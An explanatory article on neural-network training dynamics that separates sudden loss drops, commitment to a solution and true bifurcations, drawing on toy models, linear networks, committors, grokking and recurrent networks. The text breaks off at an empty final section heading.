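# Bifurcation and Commitment in Neural Network Training

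## What separates a sudden drop in loss from a choice between solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples, and engineers track progress through the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. In most runs the loss falls gradually, but in some it barely moves for thousands of steps and then drops steeply. The drop can mark the moment when the network settled on one of several solutions, but the same curve can also appear when only one outcome was possible, or when the outcome was already certain while the loss was still flat.

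### Weights, loss and noise

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study a network small enough to write out in full:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

It has one input, one output, two hidden neurons and four weights. Given a set of examples, each an input with its desired output, the training loss is half the average squared gap between f and the desired outputs. Gradient descent lowers it by the rule

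θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L is the direction in which the training loss L rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The test loss is the same error on examples that training never used. It can move the other way: when the training examples contain random errors, as they do in this model, a network can keep lowering its training loss by fitting those errors while its test loss rises.

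Gradient descent on the full set of examples is deterministic, so two runs that start from the same weights end at the same weights. In practice, training nearly always uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. SGD noise consists of the order of the batches and any random cropping or flipping of images. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including its starting weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run at some step, from which training can resume.

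Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. At a saddle the ground is level, but it falls away in some directions and rises in others. A run slows down near a saddle, as Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains, and after a long time there it moves on quickly, which gives the loss curve a plateau with a drop at its end. A basin is a connected region of low loss. (The "basin of attraction" of dynamical-systems theory is a slightly different thing, the set of starting points from which a system reaches a given resting state.)

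A *cliff* is a steep fall in test loss over a short stretch of training, whatever its cause. A run has *committed* to a *solution* once nearly all copies of it that continue training with fresh noise reach that solution. Depending on the study, a solution may be a basin, a way of behaving on new data, or an algorithm inside the network. Neither a cliff nor commitment implies a *bifurcation*, which is a qualitative change in a system's resting states as some parameter passes a critical value.

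The timing of commitment determines whether an early checkpoint can predict the final network and whether a small correction late in training can still change it. Timing matters in language models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and the resulting models differed in how well they resisted harmful requests. But a later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment does not identify a point at which the models committed.

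### Four combinations of cliff and commitment

The loss can drop suddenly even when there is only one solution to reach. In the two-neuron network, training can linger near saddles where the two neurons together compute only what one could, then speed up once they separate. Maleknia and Sato prove that the training loss has, with high probability, a single lowest point if there are at least as many examples as weights, the weights stay bounded and the random errors in the data are small. Points that differ only by swapping the neurons or flipping the signs of both weights of one neuron count as the same, since neither change affects the function. Their further claim that almost every run reaches the lowest point rests partly on simulations. If it holds, copies of a run on the plateau can leave it at different times, but almost all reach the same function.

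Such curves are common when training starts from small weights. The run may then pass a series of saddles, with the loss alternating between long plateaus and sharp drops as the network's function grows more complex. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this behaviour for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, and describes the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

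A single weight is enough to produce a sudden drop in loss that does come with a choice between solutions. The loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, which Farid also uses as an example, has two minima, at u = −1 and u = +1, separated by a hump at u = 0. Near the top of the hump, gradient descent pushes u away from zero in proportion to u itself, so u grows exponentially. The loss stays close to 1/4 until u is sizeable and then falls to zero. If we add noise of strength σ, then in the continuous-time approximation u obeys du = u dt + σ dW near the top, where dW is a random kick. The probability of ending at +1 is then Φ(√2·u/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, the two outcomes are equally likely at u = 0. At u = 0.014, about 98% of copies would end at +1, yet the loss has fallen by only 0.04%. The weight has to grow another 35-fold before the loss is down by nearly half. So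 even when the drop and the choice are parts of the same event, the choice is practically over before the loss curve visibly bends.

Noise can also spread the choice between solutions over a longer part of the descent. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this with a two-dimensional landscape in which a sloping valley splits into two branches. As a run moves downhill, the wall between the branches rises and both branches flatten, which in this model also weakens the noise. For a while, noise can push the run back and forth across the wall as the loss keeps falling, but eventually the run stays in one branch. In 2,000 simulations per setting, a higher learning rate or stronger noise delayed the last crossing and sent more runs into the flatter branch.

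The loss can also drop suddenly long after the final weights are fully determined. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network. Both networks square the signals in their hidden neurons. The student starts almost uncorrelated with the teacher. The lengths of its weight vectors adjust quickly, and then the loss plateaus near a saddle while the overlaps between student and teacher grow exponentially from tiny values. Once the overlaps are large, the loss drops suddenly to zero.

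With six student neurons and three teacher neurons, the solutions with zero error form a continuous 12-dimensional surface. Training always takes the student to the point on that surface nearest to its starting weights. This happens because ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2), where ρ is the matrix of overlaps between student and teacher neurons, keeps its initial value throughout training and determines the endpoint. Anyone who knew the starting weights and the teacher could therefore compute the final weights before training began. The proof applies to very small learning rates and very high-dimensional inputs, a limit in which SGD noise averages out. It does not show how much real noise would weaken the result, although simulations with 10,000 inputs followed the equations closely.

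A network can also commit to a solution without a sudden drop in loss. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained image classifiers, copied them at various points and let each copy continue with its own SGD noise. Copies made at the very beginning ended in different basins, as shown by a rise in error along the straight line between their weights. Copies made after two to three epochs (passes through the training data) ended in the same basin. The researchers had to compare pairs of copies to find this transition. The networks were still learning useful features long afterwards, and had to train for 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs before a simplified, linearised form of training that used those features could match full training.

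Language models give a more striking but less clean example. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They disturbed a checkpoint's weights by about one part in 100,000, then trained the disturbed and undisturbed versions on identical batches. When they disturbed the weights at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed about the most likely next word-piece in roughly 27% of cases after 1,000 further steps. The same disturbance at step 4,000 led to disagreement in 1 to 1.5% of cases. Average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of language-model loss), compared with a total fall from 5.48 to 3.92. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but gains and losses cancelled and accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Many of the changed predictions were near ties, which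 hardly affect an average. The experiment shows that something about the final model was still undetermined at step 2,000 and nearly settled at step 4,000. It does not show that training was selecting between a few distinct solutions, since the disturbed versions might equally have scattered over a continuum.

### Measuring commitment with copies

Researchers can test whether a run has committed by copying its checkpoint at step k many times, training each copy to the end with fresh noise, and counting how many reach solution A. That share estimates p(k), the probability of ending in A given the run's state at step k. If there are two possible solutions, the run has committed when p(k) is near 0 or 1. If there are more, it has committed when nearly all the copies reach the same one. Fifty copies give only a rough estimate. The standard error is 7 percentage points when p(k) is one half, and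 even if all fifty copies reach A, p(k) could plausibly be 0.94.

Chemists call the same quantity a committor. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, define it as the probability that a molecule, released from a given arrangement of its atoms with random momenta, reaches the product of a reaction before the reactant. They trace the idea to Onsager's work on ions in 1938 and a generalisation by van Kampen in 1978. In symbols, as Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, write it,

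p_B(x) = P(τ_B < τ_A | x₀ = x),

where τ_A and τ_B are the times at which the molecule first reaches reactant A and product B. Simulators estimate it much as above, typically from 50 to 100 trajectories per arrangement. The reactant has the value 0, the product 1 and the transition state 0.5. The parallel with training is close but not exact. Learning rates and data often follow a schedule, so the same weights can have a different p at a different step, and a run stops at a set time, whereas a molecule's trajectory runs until it reaches one side or the other.

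Chemistry also gives some idea of what p(k) may look like. Töpfer and colleagues note that for reactions with high energy barriers, the committor is almost a step function, with intermediate values only in a narrow region around the transition state. If training has a similar stretch, widely spaced checkpoints could miss it. The committor also doesn't have to rise steadily. In *Folding mechanism of a polymer chain with short-range attractions* (2015), the committor of a simulated chain rises and falls several times before reaching 1 as the chain folds. There is reason to expect similar wandering in training, because p(k) equals the average of p(k+1) over the noise in the next step. In individual runs p(k) drifts towards 0 or 1, while its average over all runs stays the same.

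Counting final outcomes across seeds can therefore show that more than one outcome was possible, but not when each run committed to one. Suppose half of all seeds end in solution A. The average of p(k) is then one half at every step, whether the starting weights already determined each run's outcome or the outcome stayed open until late in training. Ma and Li give the same warning about molecules, where a mean committor of 0.5 can come from values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An experimenter has to copy individual runs to find out when they committed.

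### Which solution, and how much noise

The value of p(k) depends on how the experimenter sorts the endpoints. In the student–teacher model of Bocchi and colleagues, different starting weights lead to different final weights, so comparing weights would place the commitment at step zero. But every endpoint computes the teacher's function exactly, so comparing behaviour would show only one outcome and therefore no choice between solutions. Sorting by basin is not neutral either, because Fort and colleagues found that copies in the same basin still disagree on some test images, though less than copies in different basins do. Yang and colleagues instead compared errors, dividing the number of test images that both networks get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. Reordering a network's neurons can make two networks that compute the same function look far apart in weights, but it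 does not affect this measure.

A run may also commit to different parts of its solution at different times. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that each feature a network learns has its own critical period, which occurs when that feature forms. On that view, p(k) could be near 1 for one feature while the outcome for another is still undecided.

The noise matters as much as the sorting. Yang and colleagues took checkpoints of networks learning to read handwritten digits and continued training each one without noise, so that it descended into the valley of the loss beneath it. Without noise, all copies of a checkpoint follow the same path, so p(k) is always 0 or 1. They therefore compared the endpoints from successive checkpoints and defined a "freezing time" as the earliest checkpoint after which all endpoints resemble one another. In most settings, freezing came no later than perfect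 accuracy on the training data. Raising the learning rate relative to the batch size, which strengthens SGD noise, delayed freezing.

Making one small change to the weights is a weaker test of commitment than changing the order of the data. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that the response to an imperceptibly small change in the weights goes from chaotic to stable as training proceeds. But a run that is stable under one such change may still be sensitive to the continuing disturbance from new batches. In the language-model experiments of Liu and colleagues, perturbed checkpoints trained on the same batches differed by less than 0.06 nats in held-out loss, while changing the batch order produced differences near 0.5 nats.

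The copies must also include the optimizer's state. AdamW, the variant of gradient descent that Liu and colleagues used, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Disturbing either average separated the runs about as much as disturbing the weights did, so an experimenter who saves only the weights branches from a different training state.

Finally, a run may not commit at a sharply defined step. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) infers from measurements of local curvature during training that runs diverge gradually. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't include a count of copies. If the inference is right, p(k) would settle slowly, and the step identified as the point of commitment would depend on whether the threshold is 90% or 99% of the copies.

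## Bifurcations of the loss landscape in simple models

In descriptions of training, "bifurcation" often means the moment when a network settles on a solution. Strictly, a bifurcation occurs only when a quantity called the control parameter passes a critical value. Some models of training are small enough that we can calculate every resting state, and in these models a cliff in the loss, a choice between solutions and a bifurcation are often separate events.

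### The three basic types

One variable x and one control parameter μ are enough to show the types of bifurcation that matter here. A resting state is a value of x at which dx/dt = 0. It is stable if x returns to it after a small push.

| Bifurcation | Equation | μ below zero | μ above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | dx/dt = μ − x² | no resting state | √μ stable, −√μ unstable |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = μx − x² | 0 stable, μ unstable | 0 unstable, μ stable |
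| Pitchfork | dx/dt = μx − x³ | 0 stable | 0 unstable, √μ and −√μ stable |

In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable state appear together as μ changes in one direction, and merge and vanish as it changes in the other. When they vanish, a system that was in the stable state must move elsewhere, and reversing the change in μ slightly may not return it to its original state (hysteresis). In a transcritical bifurcation, two states cross and swap stability, so there is one stable state before and one after.

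A supercritical pitchfork bifurcation replaces one stable state with two. Pitchforks usually come from a symmetry in which changing x to −x leaves the equation unchanged, so the equation favours neither branch. In a subcritical pitchfork, dx/dt = μx + x³, the outer states are unstable and exist only while μ is negative. Once μ becomes positive, x moves away from zero and settles only at some distant state that the equation does not include. Another type of bifurcation, period doubling, occurs because training moves in finite steps, and it matters at large learning rates.

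### The control parameter when the loss is fixed

Training with a fixed loss, fixed data and very small steps follows dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The weights move, but the equation itself doesn't change, so the minima and saddles stay where they are and keep their stability. In the strict sense, then, no bifurcation takes place during such a run. Even when a run leaves a saddle after a long plateau, the saddle was unstable the whole time.

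A bifurcation requires something else to vary, such as a setting that the experimenter changes between runs. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) varies the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the central control parameter is the amount of training data. A critical value found this way separates two groups of settings and does not correspond to any step within a run. A bifurcation of this kind can happen at a definite step only if a schedule changes the penalty or the learning rate partway through a run.

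Many papers nevertheless describe bifurcations during training on a fixed loss. One way to make sense of this is to treat some weights as a slowly changing parameter for the others. Suppose a small weight x follows dx/dt = mx − x³, where m is another weight, which training raises steadily from −0.5 until it settles at 1. Taken alone, x undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation when m passes zero, but the pair (x, m) has the same three resting states throughout: (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Because x shrinks while m is negative, without noise it regains its starting size only when m reaches +0.5. The state x = 0 can therefore become unstable well before any visible change.

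*Phase Transitions in Attention* explains that physicists also require a true phase transition to occur in the limit of an infinitely large system. In finite systems, the measured quantities change smoothly. A bifurcation of an equation without noise is exact even with one variable, but noise blurs it, so a smooth curve from a real network does not rule out a bifurcation.

### A steep rise without a choice, and a choice before the rise

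Setting μ = 1 in the transcritical and pitchfork equations gives two models of a run in a landscape that never changes.

The transcritical equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x). Starting from x = 0.001, x grows almost exponentially at first, reaching 0.1 at t = 4.7 and 0.9 at t = 9.1. If the loss is (1 − x)², it falls from 81% to 1% of its maximum between those two times. This appears as a plateau followed by a steep drop, even though every positive starting point leads to x = 1. Doubling the starting value moves the whole curve earlier by about 0.7 and barely alters its shape, so different seeds would change when the loss drops but not its final value.

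The pitchfork equation becomes dx/dt = x − x³, which is gradient descent on the double-well loss (x² − 1)²/4 from the previous section. Without noise, the sign of the starting value determines which of the two minima the run reaches. From x = 0.001, x reaches 0.5 only at t = 6.4. To reverse the outcome before then, a single kick has to carry x past zero, so it must be larger than x itself:

| Time | Smallest reversing kick | Loss still remaining |
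|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.02% |

Early in training, the kick needed to change a run's outcome grows tenfold every 2.3 units of time. If the largest kick the run receives is 0.01, its outcome is settled from t = 2.3 onward. If the largest kick is 0.1, the outcome is settled only from t = 4.6, when the loss has fallen by 2%. The boundary between the two outcomes is sharp, at x = 0, but a run moves away from it gradually, so the time of commitment can only be given for a stated level of noise.

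### Both equations in one linear network

The two equations also describe a very simple neural network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks without nonlinearities, the smallest of which is y = W₂W₁x. These networks compute only linear functions, but their weights follow nonlinear equations because the layers multiply each other.

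They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the weights start in a suitable arrangement, every mode develops independently. Let a be the strength of its connection into the hidden layer and b the strength of its connection out. Then, with time measured in units of one over the learning rate,

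da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

The network's response to the mode is the product u = ab. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations become

da/dt = sa − a³, du/dt = 2u(s − u).

For s = 1, the weight follows the pitchfork equation, while the response follows the logistic equation at twice the speed. The weight may end at +1 or −1, but the response ends at 1 either way, so both sets of weights compute the same function. With a second hidden neuron, the two sets are connected, because rotating the hidden layer turns one into the other without raising the loss at any point.

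Strong modes develop first, since the time a mode of strength s needs is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor. If two modes of strength 2 and 1 both start with a response of one millionth, the stronger is half learned at t = 3.6 and the weaker at t = 6.9. The loss falls by four-fifths, levels off, and then falls to zero, although each weight changes smoothly throughout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that, in networks generally, a sharp transition in test loss need not involve an abrupt change in any one component, so finding the transition does not identify the components responsible.

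Saxe and colleagues also showed that every resting point other than the best available solution is a saddle. These plateaus therefore do not involve a choice between good and bad solutions, since there is no inferior minimum to get stuck in. A network with N hidden neurons, too few to learn all the modes, learns the N strongest. In simulations, the formula approximated linear networks very well when they started from small random weights. Networks with tanh neurons behaved similarly, though the researchers expected this to depend on the task.

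SGD noise affects the timing of these steps more than their outcome. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) model the noise as a random force whose strength depends on the current weights. The network still learns its modes in order of strength, although in a six-layer example with five modes it took longer than with noiseless gradient descent. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. If the training labels contain no errors, the noise then dies away and the mode settles at the same value as without noise. If the labels contain errors, the mode keeps fluctuating. The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the data, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results.

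A network can learn part of the solution while the loss is still flat. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analyse training from very small weights of scale ρ. The directions in which the network responds line up with those in the data after a time that does not depend on ρ. The responses become sizeable only after a time proportional to log(1/ρ), and until then the loss stays at its starting value. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without delaying the alignment. By time c·log(1/ρ), the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2c), as far as its width allows. In the limit of very many modes with a continuous range of strengths, the separate drops in loss merge into a steady decline. The analysis covers training loss but not performance on new data.

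### Regularisation adds a true bifurcation

Adding an L2 penalty to the linear network supplies the missing control parameter. For a single mode, let the loss be (s − ab)² + r(a² + b²), where r is the strength of the penalty. If a = b, gradient descent gives, apart from a factor of two in speed,

da/dt = (s − r)a − a³.

This is a pitchfork bifurcation with μ = s − r. When r exceeds s, the only stable state is a = 0, and the network does not respond to the mode. When r is less than s, a settles at ±√(s − r). Across runs with increasing r, the network loses its modes one at a time, weakest first. The final error changes continuously because the response to each mode shrinks to zero as r approaches that mode's critical value.

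Ladewig and colleagues work out this cascade for linear networks of any depth and find a different kind of transition when there is more than one hidden layer. The smallest case shows why. With three weights of equal size a in a chain and a mode of strength 1, the resting states are a = 0 and any solution of

a(1 − a³) = r.

The left side never exceeds 0.472, so the network cannot retain the mode for larger r. At r = 0.472 a stable and an unstable state appear together in a saddle-node bifurcation, while a = 0 remains stable. The learned state has the lower total loss only when r is below 0.397, so between 0.397 and 0.472 it can persist even though the zero state has lower loss. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds the same structure and notes that the saddle-node does not occur with only two layers of weights.

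This model has two outcomes, in which the network computes different functions. At r = 0.1, for example, a decays to zero if it starts below about 0.10 and grows to about 0.96 if it starts above that. A run stuck at zero can reach the better solution only if noise carries it over the barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* proposes this mechanism for some late drops in test loss.

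Similar transitions appear in nonlinear networks. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) follows three networks trained on handwritten digits, each starting from a different minimum, as the L2 penalty increases, and marks five transitions. The distance of the weights from zero changed in the same way in all three networks, which the paper interprets as a sign of symmetry in the landscape. If that is right, the three minima were probably equivalent versions of one solution.

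### Interchangeable neurons

A nonlinear network has far too many weights for direct calculation, so finding a bifurcation requires reducing the problem to one variable. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) does this for networks with two layers of weights. Each hidden neuron turns an input z into the output (1 − h)z + h·tanh(z), so raising the control parameter h from 0 to 1 gradually changes the neuron from linear to nonlinear. Alexander follows a minimum of the loss as h increases and looks for a value of h at which the curvature at that minimum falls to zero in one direction.

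The method is called Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction. Let a be the distance moved along the flat direction. The loss curves upwards in all other directions, so for each a and h there is exactly one nearby position where the slope in those directions is zero. Substituting that position into the slope along the flat direction, and setting the result to zero, gives a single equation, g(a, h) = 0. Its solutions correspond one to one with the resting states of the full network near the bifurcation. The bifurcation is transcritical if g contains a squared term in a, and a pitchfork if the squared term vanishes but a cubic term remains. Alexander assumes that the original resting state exists on both sides of the critical value, which rules out a saddle-node.

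In a network with five inputs, ten hidden neurons and a weak L2 penalty, the smallest curvature fell from 0.004 to zero at h ≈ 0.72. The squared coefficient was −0.0028 and the cubic one 0.622, so the bifurcation was very nearly a pitchfork. The symmetry of tanh around zero makes the squared term small. The loss passed smoothly through the critical value along the branch that Alexander followed, so the landscape can bifurcate without an abrupt change in loss. This bifurcation occurred as the neurons became more nonlinear and did not involve training time.

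Wider networks bifurcated at larger h, from 0.37 with three hidden neurons to 0.99 with fifteen, and those with twenty or more did not bifurcate. Alexander argues that the critical h grows in proportion to width but gives two different slopes, 0.01 and 0.057 per neuron. The computed crossings rise by about 0.05 per neuron, which fits the second slope. A proof checker has confirmed the calculations of the curvature at h = 0, but not the formulas for the squared and cubic terms or for the effect of width.

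Interchangeable neurons obstruct the reduction. For example, a network of two linear neurons with equal output weights computes (w₁ + w₂)x. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount does not change the output, so the loss is already flat in that direction at h = 0. In Alexander's simulation, the curvature in that direction became negative as soon as h exceeded zero. The state with w₁ = w₂ was therefore a saddle for every positive h and did not lose stability at an intermediate value.

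A second difficulty arises with more neurons. If m identical neurons can lower the loss by becoming different, then by symmetry they have at least m − 1 independent ways of doing so at once, and one variable is no longer enough to describe the bifurcation. Alexander avoids this by giving each neuron a different, fixed output weight and adding the L2 penalty. In ordinary networks the output weights are trainable, so the neurons remain interchangeable.

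*Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the symmetry and uses equivariant degree theory, which tracks families of equivalent solutions. One of the bifurcations it identifies leaves four neurons alike and makes a fifth different. Since any of the five could be the different one, the bifurcation produces several solutions with equal loss.

A related result explains why neurons that start out alike can separate during training. Duplicating neurons at a stationary point of a narrow network, with suitable weights, gives a stationary point of a wider one. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) shows this for a family of memory networks and finds that the duplicated state is a saddle, so the copies soon drift apart. Such separations can occur in quick succession during training.

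*A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (Boukacem, Leary and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network's stored memories separate during training. The network recognises digits by comparing each image with 100 memories, which are themselves images. A setting n controls how strongly the best matches dominate. At n = 30, all the memories first came to look like a 1. By epoch 900 they had turned into a blend of digits. They then split, with some becoming 1s again and others moving towards a mixture of 4, 7 and 9. Memories that ended as 3s and memories that ended as 5s were identical until epoch 1,800.

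At each split, an individual memory can go more than one way, but the network as a whole may not, since it learned the digits in much the same order from run to run. The splits took place at saddles of a fixed landscape, whereas strict bifurcations appeared only when Boukacem and colleagues varied n in smaller versions of the network. Saddles then appeared and vanished through saddle-node bifurcations, which changed the mix of memories that training produced.

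### Tracking a bifurcation with a probe

In *Feature Lottery?*, Fuming Yang (2026) tries to detect a bifurcation in larger networks while they train. The method fits a separate model, called a probe, to the vectors z that the network produces from its inputs. The probe is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as K round clouds, each centred on a prototype. All clouds share a precision β, the inverse of their variance. The probe trains alongside the network but does not influence it.

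Suppose that all K prototypes sit at the average of z. In directions that separate them, the curvature of the probe's loss is

(β/K)(1 − βσ²),

where σ² is the variance of z along the direction of separation. As β increases, the curvature first reaches zero in the direction of greatest variance, at the critical precision

β_c = 1/λmax(Cov z).

Cov z is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and its largest eigenvalue λmax is their variance in the direction in which they vary most. The prototypes can separate once each cloud is narrower than the data are in that direction. Their separation ε then follows a noisy pitchfork equation, dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise, where α is a positive constant.

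The result is well supported for a fixed set of vectors. Physicists derived an equivalent critical temperature for a clustering method in 1990, and Yang's numerical test agreed with the formula to four decimal places. When the network is also training, β_c changes along with its representations. Yang proves that β and β_c must cross, but the proof assumes that β starts below β_c and eventually stays above it, so the conclusion adds little to these assumptions. The proof also assumes that β_c does not rise in the long run, but it did rise in Yang's own image experiments.

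#### Grokking

The delay between β crossing β_c and a visible change is especially long in grokking, where a network's performance on test data improves suddenly long after it has fitted its training data. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 97. Averaged over three seeds, β crossed β_c at step 37, the network had memorised its training data by about step 250, and test accuracy jumped near step 8,900. Yang concludes that the network became able to generalise within the first 40 steps and then spent thousands of steps escaping from a saddle.

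The saddle at step 37, however, belongs to the probe's loss. The derivation doesn't show that it is also a saddle of the transformer's own loss, where the long wait takes place. When the crossing happens also depends on the probe's starting precision, which Yang set by hand. With a high enough starting value, the probe would have been past the critical point at step zero, as happened when Yang attached it directly to the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In one seed, the crossing stayed at step 40 when the number of prototypes changed from 2 to 50. But the transformer trained identically in all of these cases, so the test shows only that the number of prototypes in the probe hardly matters early on.

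The crossing also doesn't distinguish runs that generalise from runs that don't. It came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs of the main comparison, including three without weight decay (the steady shrinking of the weights during training). Those three had still not generalised after 50,000 steps, and they ended with the highest ratio of β to β_c of any group.

Weight decay strongly affected the wait, which in the modulo-97 runs was about 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0, 38,150 at 0.3 and 147,000 at 0.1. Yang finds that a power law, with the wait proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, fits these times better than a formula for noise-driven escape over a barrier, although it underestimates the wait by 26% at a weight decay of 0.2. These times are useful evidence about how long grokking takes, but an experimenter could measure them without the probe.

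#### Image networks

Yang also attached the probe to image networks that learn without labels. With one stabilising component removed from training, the ratio β/β_c departed from that of a normal run by epoch 2, while clustering accuracy did so only by epoch 10 and ended at 25% instead of 55%. In a run with smaller batches, the ratio departed just as early, but accuracy ended higher than normal, at about 70%. Removing the slowly updated "teacher" network partway through training shifted the ratio within a single batch.

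The ratio therefore responds quickly to changes in the representation but does not indicate whether they will help or harm. Yang ran each condition with only one seed and chose the thresholds for a departure after seeing the results. As a control, Yang trained a network to recognise the rotation of images, a task that does not encourage clustering, and found only a weak relation between the ratio and clustering.

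#### The lottery itself

The paper's title comes from its experiments with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activity inside another model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Yang trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, keeping the model's weights fixed. At the crossing, all the directions that separate the prototypes become unstable together, so the linear calculation doesn't determine which prototype goes where. Yang infers that each feature acquires its identity in a kind of lottery around this moment.

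To test this, Yang measured how closely each feature matches a part of speech. A feature's purity is the share of the 100 word-pieces that activate it most strongly that belong to their most common part of speech. A feature that responded at random would score about 0.22. Yang then compared the ranking of features by purity at each step with their ranking at the end, step 20,000:

| Step | Rank correlation with final purity |
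|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Features in the top tenth at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training, reached an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. These figures and the correlation of 0.41 are averages over three seeds. Dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features gave correlations between 0.26 and 0.41, and a second type of autoencoder showed the same pattern. Common words do not explain the result, since the correlation stayed between 0.37 and 0.51 in every group when features were grouped by word frequency.

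Early purity partly predicts final purity, at least in autoencoders trained on this layer of this model. But a rank correlation of 0.41 means the early ranking accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the final ranking. Much of the final ranking formed between step 2,154 and step 10,000. Purity is also a poor measure of what a feature represents, since a feature that switched from nouns to verbs could keep the same score.

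A different measurement suggests that feature identities settle earlier. Yang matched features at each step to those of the finished autoencoder by the word-pieces that activate them. The average similarity rose from 0.13 before step 200 to 0.92 by step 1,212. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.41, unless the 100 strongest activations, on which purity depends, keep changing after the overall pattern has settled. Matching each feature to its best available partner may also raise the similarity. Yang rejected a purity correlation based on the same kind of matching because it was already near 0.30 at the start of training.

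The evidence that a pitchfork bifurcation explains the correlation is weaker than the evidence for the correlation itself. The calculation describes prototypes in a Gaussian mixture, but an autoencoder's features train on a different loss. Yang placed the onset at step 261 because a measure of clustering peaked there, not because β crossed β_c. In a simulation of 200 coupled pitchfork equations, the early and late positions had a correlation of 0.95. The theory predicts a positive correlation in the autoencoder, but not the observed value of 0.41.

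A positive correlation can also arise without any lottery. If every feature followed the logistic equation towards high purity, those that started ahead would stay ahead for most of the run, even though each had only one possible outcome. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to train copies of an autoencoder separately from step 1,000 and check whether each feature ended up responding to the same words in every copy.

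## Bifurcations in recurrent networks and at large learning rates

When the loss is fixed and the steps are very small, training has no bifurcation in the strict sense. But ordinary training can still involve bifurcations, because some networks are themselves dynamical systems and because real training steps are not infinitely small. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activity back into itself:

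h(t+1) = F(h(t), θ).

Here h is the activity of the neurons, t counts steps within a sequence, and the weights θ stay fixed. The weights are the control parameters of this system, so any training update can move the network across a critical value. Training is a separate system, in which θ changes with each update and the learning rate is the control parameter. A bifurcation in either system can make the loss jump, even if every copy of the run would end in the same basin.

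### How a small weight change makes the loss jump

Suppose we train a single neuron to hold a memory by keeping its activity h near 0.77 for 100 steps. The activity starts at 1 and follows h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b). Training adjusts only b.

At b = −0.52, the activity has stable resting states at 0.77 and −0.99, with an unstable one between them. Starting from 1, it settles at 0.77. As b decreases, the upper stable state and the unstable state approach each other, and at b = −0.533 they merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. At b = −0.55, activity starting from 1 falls very slowly near the former upper resting state and is still at 0.60 after 20 steps. It is below zero by step 26 and then settles near −0.99. The average squared error over the 100 steps rises from less than 0.001 to 2.3, although b has changed by only 0.03.

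If training moves b the other way, the same bifurcation creates the memory state and the loss drops sharply. The loss has only one minimum in b, so the drop does not select one solution over another. The resting states at 0.77 and −0.99 both belong to a network with the same weights, and the starting activity determines which one it reaches, so they are not two solutions either. The size of the jump also depends on the sequence length. Over 20 steps, the error at b = −0.55 would be only 0.007.

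### Finding bifurcations during training

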